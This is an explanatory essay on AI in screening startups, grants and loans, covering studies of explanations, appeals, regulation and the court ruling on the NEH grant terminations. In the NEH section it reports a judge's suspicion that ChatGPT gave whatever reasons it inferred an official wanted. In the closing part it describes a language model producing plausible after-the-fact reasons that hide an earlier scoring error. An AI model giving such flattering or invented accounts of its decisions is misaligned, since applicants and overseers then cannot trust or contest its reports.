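A probability is quicker to read than a rationale and contains no argument. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people and an AI working together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations brought no apparent benefit over showing the AI's confidence. The paper also criticises earlier studies that credited explanations with improving people's accuracy, because the AI in those studies was so much better than the people that it would have been more accurate deciding alone.

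A probability is helpful only if it tends to be low when the AI is wrong. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did slightly worse than those who saw only the model's answer. Venture investors also can't tell from Hollin's outcome alone whether a forecast of a 12% chance of success was accurate. A firm would need years of results from many companies to learn whether those given a 12% chance succeed about 12% of the time.

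A firm can avoid much of that delay by predicting something that happens sooner. *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that MIT Solve later built with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington. The tool estimates each application's probability of passing the first round and sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". People decide only on the last group. MIT Solve can test these probabilities within one competition, but they predict reviewers' opinions, not the venture's success.

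Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the "To Review" applications, depending on the competition. They also audited 80 applications that the tool had decided alone and agreed with 70 of its decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, an error that a later round can correct. In the other two, it had failed an application that staff passed, but on a second look staff decided that the tool had been right about one. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so the share of rejections that were mistaken is unknown.

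The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. When the tool and staff both failed an application, staff judged at least one of the tool's listed reasons to be wrong 53% of the time. This complicates the advice to check the reasons, because a screener who overrode the tool whenever a reason was false would have advanced about half of these applications, although staff thought all of them should fail. A false reason is grounds for looking at the application again, but the recommendation may still be right.

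Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a similar division of labour in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. A drawback of this policy in venture screening is that the software may confidently reject the unusual companies that investors most want to find. Having people review a random sample of confident rejections would show how often this happens.

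### Choosing a display by testing it

The right display also depends on which mistakes do more harm. In fraud checks, a rationale that makes staff more willing to stop a doubtful payment may be worth some false alarms. In early venture screening, wrongly advancing a company wastes an hour or two of a partner's time, while wrongly rejecting one can mean the firm misses its best investment. A display that makes rejections more persuasive is therefore a bad fit for early screening, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

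A firm could test this on its own staff with old applications whose merits it now knows. It would include some recommendations it knows are wrong, show rationales to a random half of the screeners, and count overrides of right and wrong recommendations separately. If rationales cut the share of wrong recommendations that screeners override from 80% to 40%, as Ayoubi reports for MIT Solve, about 25 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 300 in each group, which is more than most firms could collect. Finding no difference in a small test therefore would not show that the rationales are harmless.

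## What founders and applicants do with the reasons they are given

Founders can use the reasons for a refusal to correct a factual mistake, to improve their company, or to decide whether to stop. Each use needs different information:

| What the founder wants to do | What she needs to know | What Hollin might read |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake | The facts the software recorded | "Paying customers: none" |
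| Improve | A change that would be enough, covering every obstacle | "Four more paying customers would have reached the pass mark" |
| Decide whether to stop | Her standing among applicants, how reliable the score is, and which obstacles she can't remove | "Ranked 35th of 200; we back ten" |

"Weak early sales" would not tell Hollin's founders that the software missed their three paying farms, but "paying customers: none" would.

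An applicant with several obstacles usually has to remove them all, and sometimes that is impossible. Under the three sets of American benefit rules that Arunkumar modelled, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons would have stood whatever the applicant did, because facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough for a refusal. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants.

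Someone in that position needs a *semi-factual* explanation, which names a change that would not have helped. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank refuses Cora, aged 57, a loan of $14,318. The bank could tell her only that it would still have refused her a loan of $1,397, or it could add that her age was the reason. People preferred explanations that included the reason. Knowing the reason would also alert Cora to possible age discrimination.

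A fund that never backs hardware could tell Hollin that fifty paying customers would not have changed its decision. The founders could then stop applying to such funds without giving up on the company.

### What founders did when they learned their rank

A refusal without reasons is weak evidence that a company should close. Walker (2026), in *Only 0.2 Percent of Pitch Decks Lead to Funding*, reports that 4,500 decks led to 11 cheques. Even if all 11 went to companies among the best 45, 34 of those 45 were still refused. The founder may also have asked the wrong investor. Schlosser (2026), in *Longtime investor Martin Tobias says no to 99% of startups*, reports that Tobias now offers founders a $20 AI tool meant to help them find an investor who will say yes.

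Howell (2021), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied what founders do when they learn more than whether they won. Her working paper covers 4,328 ventures in 87 competitions where founders presented new ventures to a panel of judges. In 53 of these, losers learned only that they had lost. In the other 34, founders received a private email with their venture's rank, both overall and on criteria such as team or technology. The organisers hadn't advertised these emails, so founders couldn't choose a competition for its feedback.

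Howell compared losers in the bottom half of the ranking with losers in the top half. She counted a venture as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. The bottom half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to survive when founders didn't know their rank, and 14.8 points less likely when they did. She estimates the effect of bad news as the difference, 8.6 points. Since 66% of ventures closed anyway, that is about 13% more closures. Most of the response came within six months.

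Part of that difference comes from founders who received good news. Learning their rank seems to have encouraged founders who nearly won to continue at least as much as it pushed the weakest to close their startups.

Most of those who quit probably made a sensible choice. The judges' ranks predicted success even among losers who never saw them. Moving up a tenth of the ranking was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of raising outside money, compared with an average chance of 24%. None of the low-ranked ventures whose founders weren't told their rank became a big success.

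Comments on a business plan can also make a startup more likely to survive. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, summarises an experiment with 88 teams in an accelerator. Every team received $40,000, and a random half also received unsolicited written feedback on their plans. The teams that received feedback raised about $15,000 more on average and were more likely to survive. SSTI, an American innovation policy group, attributes the study to Wagner and notes that his measure of survival, an active internet presence four years after the programme, is open to dispute. A website can stay online after the business has closed, and with only 44 teams in each half, a few large investments could explain much of the extra money.

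Founders learn where they stand from a rank and can learn what to fix from comments. Wagner's teams had also already won a place and some money, so they had less reason to quit. Either difference could explain why the two studies' findings on survival differ. In *From critique to catalyst*, Leatherbee, Motley and Katila studied 316 teams led by academics and found that they often changed their business ideas, so founders do seem to act on criticism.

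In an experiment with 553 science and technology startups, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (*Learning to Quit?*, 2024) found that startups given a short, intensive course were more likely to close and did so sooner. Among the startups that survived, those with training were more likely to raise outside funding.

### Whether an AI score deserves the same response

People supplied the ranks and comments in these studies. Founders would probably respond to an AI's ranking too if they trusted it, but they might be wrong to trust it.

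On average, about 17 judges scored each venture in Howell's data. Founders could see how many judges there were and responded less when there were fewer. Founders would have good reason to be similarly cautious about a single AI score. Running the same model 17 times would show how much its scores vary, but a systematic error in the model could affect all 17 scores.

Individual human judges are also unreliable. Fitzgerald and Ray's *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make decisions?* (2025) examined more than 18,500 scores that staff at an American accelerator gave to over 7,000 startups. If the accelerator had screened each startup by its lowest score, almost half of the companies it eventually chose might not have reached a first interview. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school scored the startup 8 to 11% higher than other judges did. This bias disappeared when judges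 assessed startups as a panel.

Averaging the scores of different judges dilutes their individual quirks, but a quirk in an AI model affects every applicant it scores, so ten refusals from funds that use the same model give an applicant little more information than one.

Before closing a company because of a low AI score, a founder should ask how often companies with such scores have failed, though many firms won't know. Mistaken scores may also harm some founders more than others. In Howell's data, women were more than twice as responsive to negative feedback as men. If the same holds for AI scores, a model that wrongly gave low scores to equal numbers of men and women would lead more women than men to close good companies.

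### Spotting a wrong decision

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested which explanations help people challenge an algorithm's mistakes. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they had applied for credit, and paid them for correct answers. Each person judged five decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four explanations:

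| | All the data available to the algorithm | Factors it used and their importance | Those factors, with averages and data sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
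| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People were good at spotting a wrong fact whichever explanation they saw. More than nine in ten objected when the algorithm had recorded a debt collection that wasn't in the applicant's profile. This is the best evidence that funders should show applicants the facts their software recorded.

Bad reasoning was harder to spot, and people were worse at spotting it when they were given more detail about the algorithm. In one case, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collections. People who saw the exact rule could confirm that the algorithm had followed it. Belton and colleagues suggest that this may have distracted them from asking whether the rule was sensible. The amount of information may also have hidden the mistakes.

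The explanation that worked best overall listed data the algorithm did not use, so it was less informative about the real reasons. People who saw it were also less likely to know which factor mattered most. A faithful explanation can therefore help applicants understand a rule without helping them see that it is bad. Belton and colleagues used a simplified algorithm and warn that the results may not apply elsewhere.

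People also misjudge whether an explanation has taught them how to get a better result. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, had 400 French adults imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They received no explanation, a table of points, a Shapley attribution or a counterfactual explanation:

| | None | Points table | Shapley attribution | Counterfactual |
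|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the application (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Correct answers on how to change it (out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Correct answers on what other changes would do (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The attribution made people feel more capable but hardly improved their answers. They learned which inputs mattered but not which values would have worked, and one correct answer was surprising, since asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would have improved their chances. Counterfactuals helped people change the amount and length of the loan but made them worse at predicting the effect of anything else. The points table did best on both tests. Each group had about 100 people and saw only one loan, so the ranking might differ for a grant or a pitch.

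### Feeling fairly treated

An explanation can reduce complaints by hiding the grounds for them. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, gave 800 people a hypothetical loan refusal. For half of them, the algorithm had refused the loan because the applicant was a woman. In that half, 55% of the people given no explanation criticised the decision, compared with 38% of those given a counterfactual explanation.

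The counterfactual mentioned only the loan's amount and length, so it couldn't show that sex had mattered. People who saw it criticised the sexist refusal about as often as the ordinary one (38% and 39%), but people who saw a Shapley attribution rated the sexist decision as less fair. A lender that chose the explanation with the fewest complaints would have chosen the one that hid the discrimination.

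Preference is a poor test for the same reason. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports that prospective consumers preferred a specially trained language model's mortgage explanations on measures such as clarity and trust. A lender can't tell from those ratings whether a wrongly refused customer would notice the mistake.

Funders also can't rely on repeat applications as evidence that an assessment is fair or that founders consider it fair. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which 1,497 people played small-business owners applying for loans. They could pay to try to raise their credit score, apply again or stop. In some versions, the algorithm was biased against one group. In the first experiment, it approved that group 20 percentage points less often at the same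 credit score. Members of the disadvantaged group considered the algorithm less fair, but they were just as willing to improve and reapply.

It is less clear what does make people feel fairly treated. Gemalmaz and Yin report that in a loan study, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), explanations and the chance to contest a decision affected perceived fairness, while human oversight made little difference. On that evidence, a chance to object would reassure founders more than a promise that a person is involved.

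The style of an explanation may matter little to most founders, who get only a single letter. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles.

*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) cites research in which applicants who saw their scores relative to those of the successful candidates found the process fairer but thought less of themselves. Ranks like those in Howell's competitions may affect founders in the same way.

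### Writing to please the scorer

Once founders know a criterion, they can meet it by improving the company or by changing the words in the deck. Suppose a fund announces that it gives points for paying customers, and those points are worth V to a founder. Winning real customers takes effort r but also brings a benefit b, because customers are worth having anyway. Calling pilot users "customers" takes only the effort of rewriting the deck, w. A check exposes the false claim with probability q, in which case the founder gets no points.

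gain from real improvement = V + b − r

gain from changed wording = (1 − q) × V − w

Real improvement is the better choice when

q × V + b > r − w

It must also be better than doing nothing, so V + b must be greater than r. Suppose V is £20,000, b is £6,000 and r is £15,000:

| Situation | w | q | Gain from real improvement | Gain from changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder pays a writer | £3,000 | 35% | £11,000 | £10,000 |
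| An AI tool rewrites the deck for free | £0 | 35% | £11,000 | £13,000 |
| The AI tool is free, but the fund checks more claims | £0 | 50% | £11,000 | £10,000 |

Easy rewriting can thus make a useful criterion useless, even if founders are no less honest than before. More checking can make the criterion useful again.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 30 have paying customers. Before the fund announces that its AI assessment considers paying customers, 24 of the 30 mention theirs and 6 other applicants falsely claim to have some, so 80% of the claims are true. Afterwards, all 30 mention their customers, but 45 others falsely claim to have some, so only 40% of the claims are true. If the fund exposed every false claim and ten more founders responded by winning real customers, all 40 remaining claims would be true. Even without such checks, the announcement helps the six founders who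 had customers but hadn't mentioned them.

Disclosure works best for criteria that a fund can check and that are worth meeting anyway. Having paying customers is one example, since an investor can call them. Disclosing a criterion like "ambitious vision" is less useful because applicants may be able to meet it just by improving their writing. A previous company sale is easy to check, but a founder who lacks one can almost never get one in time to apply, so disclosing that criterion mostly helps founders decide where not to apply.

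Reporting from 2026 shows that rewriting has become easy and common. In *AI Pitch Decks*, Stanislavova (2026) describes investors facing a "sea of sameness" as founders use AI to write their decks. She also cites a Fast Company survey in which 72% of the venture capitalists who responded used AI to review decks. In Thomvest's *AI on Both Sides of the Table*, the investor Charles Hudson describes ten teams with the same problem, the same models and the same AI-generated pitch, sometimes differing only in the founders' names.

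Founders can also practise on scoring software. SaaStr, a company for software founders, runs an AI tool that scores pitch decks from 0 to 100. SaaStr reports that of more than 700 decks, fewer than 15% scored above 70. Some of its advice is about presentation, such as getting investors interested by the third slide. A founder could follow that advice and raise her score without changing her company.

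Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, reports that investors now screen founders by how they use AI in emails and decks. None of this reporting shows that disclosed criteria caused the sameness, which could come from founders using the same tools. But the reporting does suggest that w is now close to zero for most founders.

### How much to disclose

Supporters of fuller disclosure can point out that some founders already learn what funds look for from accelerators, advisers and existing backers, so secrecy mainly harms founders without connections. They can also argue that if founders can meet a criterion just by changing their wording, the fund should replace that criterion instead of hiding it.

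An imperfect criterion can be useful while few people exploit it. Once every founder can paste a fund's criteria into an AI tool, the fund may have to rely on signs that are harder to fake, such as famous backers or previous company sales, which favour well-connected founders even more. The experiment by Belton and colleagues also suggests that publishing the exact rule may not help applicants challenge it.

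Under partial disclosure, a fund would show all applicants the facts it recorded about them, their rough rank and the criteria it can check. It would withhold the exact weights and the phrases that earn points. Founders could still correct mistakes and decide whether to stop, and they would know which real improvements count.

The strongest objection to withholding criteria is that the fund chooses which ones to withhold. It could hide any embarrassing criterion by claiming that applicants would game it, and John-Mathews's counterfactuals show how an explanation can be useful to applicants while hiding discrimination. To prevent this, an independent reviewer would have to see and test the full method.

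The risk of gaming doesn't justify withholding the facts a fund has recorded about a startup, since founders can support a correction with invoices or other evidence the fund can check. The fund could give less weight to criteria it can't check, such as vision, so founders would gain less from polishing their prose.

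## Records, appeals and who answers for the decision

Hollin's founders can send a fund the invoices from their three paying farms, but the invoices will change nothing unless somebody reads them and has the authority to correct the score. Accountability means that a person must answer for a decision. They have to give the reasons for it and, if the reasons are bad, put it right or face the consequences. An explanation helps with this if people take five steps:

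| Step | In Hollin's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm records its reasons when it decides | It saves "paying customers: none" with the score of 55 | Staff can think of a better reason later, and nobody can prove otherwise |
| A named person reviews them | One partner signs off the rejection | Staff blame the software, and its vendor blames the staff |
| The applicant can dispute them | The founders send their invoices | The people who know about the mistake can't report it |
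| Someone with power to change the result reconsiders | A second partner can send Hollin to the investment committee | The founders get a polite reply and the same result |
| An outsider can inspect the record | An auditor finds that the software misses small type in many decks | The firm handles one complaint at a time and never sees the pattern |

The steps depend on one another. Founders can't dispute reasons that nobody wrote down, and a partner who never sees the recorded facts has little to review. A firm that expects no inspection can also leave anything that looks bad out of the record.

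### The cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and archives, worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to show how officials used AI to choose which grants to terminate.

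President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff began by rating each grant's connection with DEI and related subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, took over. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of awarding grants.

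Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate among those that NEH staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters (about 20 words). Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

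| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| An edition of surviving inscribed laws from ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
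| A documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It deals with gender-based violence and amplifies "marginalized voices" |

In 20 words, ChatGPT could name a topic, but could hardly state a criterion and the evidence that a project met it. It did not always keep to the limit, since its answer about plastics ran to more than 160 characters. ChatGPT wrote "Yes" or "No" before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was giving whatever reasons it inferred Fox wanted. Nobody tested this, and the words "at all" in the question may explain many of the "Yes" answers.

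ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature, on the grounds that the second "focuses on veterans". The pair resembles the paired audits that researchers run deliberately, but it was not a controlled test because the projects differed in other ways too. McMahon still treated the difference in answers as a distinction based on race, which she could see only because the spreadsheet held both answers.

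By law, the NEH's chair has the power to award its grants. Nobody told the acting chair, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written the reasons for ending grants. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and sent them with McDonald's name typed at the bottom, a signature McMahon called a "fig leaf".

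The letters did not include ChatGPT's reasons. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and invited them to contact McDonald with "only urgent questions". Recipients could not have learned from this letter that anyone had connected a Dutch colonial house with DEI, so it gave them no way to dispute the connection.

Even the court had trouble getting the record. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller search and let the plaintiffs question witnesses, the government produced about 3,700 more, which revealed DOGE's part in the decisions and the use of ChatGPT.

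### What the court decided

The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and said the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating" it. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant.

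The court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing grant holders for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived link with the previous administration. It also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. Finally, it ruled that Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants.

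McMahon's ruling did not rest on a right to an explanation. It did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts usually use to review whether an agency gave adequate reasons. The written reasons mattered as evidence of why officials had objected to the projects. When lawyers asked Fox why a documentary about the massacre of Black people in Colfax, Louisiana, counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

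The court therefore did not need to find out whether ChatGPT's sentences accurately described how it had reached its answers, because officials had made those sentences their own reasons by acting on them. The same reasoning would not settle a dispute over a VC firm's score, where the founders want to know what lowered the score.

If Fox had asked only for a yes or no, the plaintiffs would have had much less to quote, although his search terms, which included "Tribal" and "Gay", would still have counted against him. Officials who fear a lawsuit therefore have an incentive to write down as little as possible, and only a duty to keep records can counter that incentive.

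McMahon permanently barred the government from "enforcing, implementing, or giving any effect to" the terminations, as quoted in the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. According to a summary by the law firm Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), the government must reinstate the grants and may not spend the money elsewhere. Grant holders may still need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get a court to order payment. The government had 60 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, so anyone relying on the ruling should check its current status.

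The ruling also has limited reach. The case concerned grants that people already held, and the First and Fifth Amendments bind the government, not private foundations or VC firms. An applicant rejected by a private fund could not bring the same claims.

### A grant scheme designed with human review

The "la Caixa" Foundation tested its screening software for a year before letting it affect applicants. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the test and the first year of real use. They work for the foundation or for the companies that supplied the system, so their evaluation is not independent.

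The software consists of three biomedical language models, two versions of BioLinkBERT and one of BioELECTRA. The developers trained them on the full texts of earlier proposals and the scores from 1 to 8 that peer reviewers gave them. Each model sorts new proposals into three classes, and in 2023 the bottom class corresponded to scores below 5.54. The software flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review.

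To help these reviewers, the software also scores each section of a proposal alone, and then the whole text with each section left out in turn. In one example, the score rose when the software left out the section on ethical and social issues. A reviewer would then know which section to read closely, but not what was wrong with it. The models have no criteria of their own and only detect similarities to proposals that did badly. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the weak explanations the system's main limitation.

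In the 2022 trial, all 546 proposals went through normal peer review while the software ran, so the foundation could see how the flagged proposals would have fared. The last row of the table shows the later round that Briefly summarises.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by reviewers | Share of flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 36% |
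| Later round | 714 | 122 | 46 | 38% |

The first percentage is uncertain because the paper is unclear about which proposals the 30 rescues came from. In the paper's flow chart, the 30 rescues are among the 116, but the text could mean that they came from all 229 proposals the reviewers in the trial read. The other 113 were 100 that only one or two of the models had put in the bottom class and 13 that none had.

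Once reviewers had confirmed a removal, the applicant could not contest it or resubmit the proposal on the basis of their feedback. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call for an appeal, partly because the reviewers read the proposals only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the software. They also want the programme's website and rules to describe the automated step, but do not report what applicants in either year were told about it.

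In a later abstract, two "la Caixa" Foundation staff members, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, describe the software as currently in use. The foundation's 2026 rules for a separate healthcare research programme allow no appeal at the eligibility stage, where staff check formal requirements and notify rejected applicants by email.

A funder can also let applicants opt out of AI assessment beforehand. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial of AI for shortlisting in which the organisers told applicants about the AI and gave them this choice. Opting out protects people who distrust the software, but applicants who stay in still need a way to challenge a mistaken score.

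### Whether human review catches the mistakes

The "la Caixa" reviewers overturned between a quarter and two fifths of the software's flags, so they were not approving whatever it proposed. At the NEH, the government couldn't point to one case where Fox had overturned ChatGPT's answer. An override rate near zero is a good reason to suspect that nobody is really reviewing, but a high rate doesn't show that the reviewers are catching the right cases.

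Suppose software rejects 100 proposals, ten of them wrongly. A reviewer who overturns 30 of the rejections at random will, on average, correct three of the ten errors. A better reviewer might overturn only 12 and correct nine, which helps applicants far more despite the lower override rate.

The 2022 trial is the only "la Caixa" round in which anyone could check this. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the final interviews, but two proposals that both reviewers had agreed to discard later won funding through the normal process. The software had flagged one of them. The other was among 13 proposals that no model had flagged and that the foundation had mixed into the batch. The reviewers knew the batch included some unflagged proposals. Both funded projects were quite unlike the programme's usual winners.

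In real use, reviewers would never have seen the other project, so only the flagged one would have lost its grant. In 2023, one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews but did not win. Across both years, the reviewers rescued 65 proposals that won nothing and missed the one flagged proposal that won. It would be unfair to conclude much about their judgement from this, because the programme funds only about one proposal in 20. Even 65 average proposals would include only about three winners, and the rescued ones were probably weaker than average.

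Since 2023 the foundation has had no way to count such losses, because it doesn't send even a random sample of the confirmed removals to peer review.

The reviewers worried that knowing the software had flagged a proposal would keep them from reading it neutrally. The foundation replied that they had to know in order to apply a standard of reasonable doubt, and that rescuing a weak proposal is a much less serious mistake than discarding a good one. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues now hope to give reviewers better explanations. That could backfire, since screeners in the MIT Solve experiment who saw rationales overturned fewer of the mistaken rejections. The foundation could test new explanations the way it tested the software, on a round where they can't hurt anyone.

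Human review can also give applicants someone to hold responsible, even if it catches few mistakes. But a reviewer can take responsibility for a decision only with enough information about it and the power to change it. McDonald's name was on every letter, but he didn't know where the reasons had come from and could not stop the terminations.

### What the UK regulator asks of an investment firm

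An investment firm authorised by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to decide in advance who is responsible for what. The FCA's general rules also apply to decisions made with AI, though the details vary with the type of firm, and some rules do not apply to small fund managers.

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the people who run a firm need the FCA's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who tested the scoring software on old deals, tracked overrides and followed up reported errors would have a good defence even if the software later failed, unlike one who bought it after a demonstration and never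 looked at it again. The regime is meant to prevent signatures like McDonald's, because the manager named in the statement should be the one who runs the activity.

The rules on systems and controls require a firm to have clear lines of responsibility, effective procedures for managing risk and safeguards for its information systems. It must also keep orderly records that are detailed enough for the FCA to check whether it has followed the rules. For many investment services, it must keep these records for at least five years, and the original entry must remain readable after any correction.

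These duties protect investors and markets. A founder who pitches to a fund is not its client, so she generally can't demand to see the record or take a rejection to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints. The rules also don't expressly require a firm to record why it turned down a startup, so it could hold detailed files on the 20 companies it backed and almost nothing on the thousands its software filtered out. But if the FCA asked how the firm selects investments, a firm that couldn't reconstruct how its software filtered startups would find it hard to show that it was in control of the process.

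### When a vendor supplies the model

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that hands a critical or important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for that function. The firm must keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier, and the firm, its auditors and the FCA must have access to the relevant data.

It is debatable whether a startup score bought from a vendor falls under these rules. The rules treat standardised services such as market information and price feeds as not critical, and the vendor could argue that its scores are another data feed. That argument is weak if the score alone determines which companies a partner sees. The general duties on systems and controls apply in either case.

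Suppose a vendor's software misses the small type in Hollin's deck. The vendor is best placed to find out why and to fix the fault for all its customers. But the firm chose the software, set the pass mark at 60 and decided that nobody would look at companies below it. The founders have no contract with the vendor, so they will complain to the firm, which has to deal with the complaint itself. Whether the firm can recover costs from the vendor depends on the contract between them. Under EU data protection law the vendor may also owe the founders an explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet did in its case, and it can't refuse merely by citing trade secrets.

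A firm can deal with a complaint only if the vendor cooperates, so it should agree on terms before it buys. It needs notice of changes to the model, copies of the logs and help with disputed scores. Many vendors build their products on a language model from another company, and that company may withdraw an old version whatever the vendor has promised. The firm should therefore keep its own copy of everything the software produced.

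### What a decision record must hold

Somebody who checks a decision a year later needs to be able to separate the software's mistakes from the firm's:

| What to keep | What a later checker can find out |
|---|---|
| The application as received and the facts the software extracted | Whether the software misread it |
| The text of outside sources, with dates | Whether they backed the assessment at the time |
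| The model's version, settings and full instructions | Whether a rerun would be a fair test |
| The raw output and any later adjustments | Which step lowered the score |
| The weights, the pass mark and the baseline of any attribution | Which reasons depend on the firm's own choices |
| Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took and what they decided | Whether a person really reviewed it |
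| What the firm told the applicant | Whether the letter matches the recorded reasons |
| Any dispute and its result | Whether disputes ever change anything |

Firms easily forget to keep the text of outside sources. DealsFlow doesn't save it at the screening stage, even though a company can rewrite its website in an afternoon.

A full record also has a drawback for founders, since it keeps their career histories and a low opinion of them on file for years. EU and UK data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A firm could delete most of the file once the time for disputes and audits has passed, and keep only anonymous figures for tracking errors.

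### Why asking the model again is not enough

Suppose the founders complain in November about a score from March, and the firm kept only the number. An analyst gives the deck to the current model and asks why Hollin scored 55. The model finds the three paying farms in the small type and attributes the score to the founders' inexperience. But in March, the earlier model had wrongly recorded that Hollin had no paying customers. The new explanation is plausible and its facts are correct, but it hides the mistake the founders are complaining about.

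Even if the model hasn't changed since it scored a startup, it can't be relied on to explain the score later. A language model doesn't retain its calculations from an earlier session, so it can only infer what might connect the deck to the score, as anyone else could. An analyst who asks why a startup scored 55 also implies that there was a good reason for the score.

American courts have long applied a similar rule to officials. McMahon recounts that in an earlier decision in the NEH case, the court held that it had to judge the agency on its reasons at the time and could not accept "post hoc rationalizations".

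Rerunning the model is useful if the firm kept the inputs, the instructions and the model version. The firm can then correct the customer count and test the recorded reason instead of replacing it with a new one.

### Appeals that can change the result

The simplest appeal is a correction of fact. If the invoices raise Hollin's early sales rating from 6 to 9, its total goes from 55 to 61 and it passes. Someone other than the partner who approved the rejection should handle the appeal, because that partner would have to admit a mistake to uphold it.

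Appeals limited to facts would miss some of the worst decisions. The description of the house in Albany was accurate, but the mistake was treating it as a reason to end the grant. Applicants therefore need to be able to dispute criteria too. Because criteria affect everyone, an outside reviewer who can compare many cases may be better able to challenge them than a single applicant.

Handling appeals could be manageable, though firms may fear otherwise. If a VC firm's software rejected 950 of 1,000 leads a week, one in 20 of the rejected companies appealed, and each appeal took ten minutes, the firm would need about eight hours a week. The "la Caixa" Foundation removed 63 proposals in 2023, so it could have reconsidered every one.

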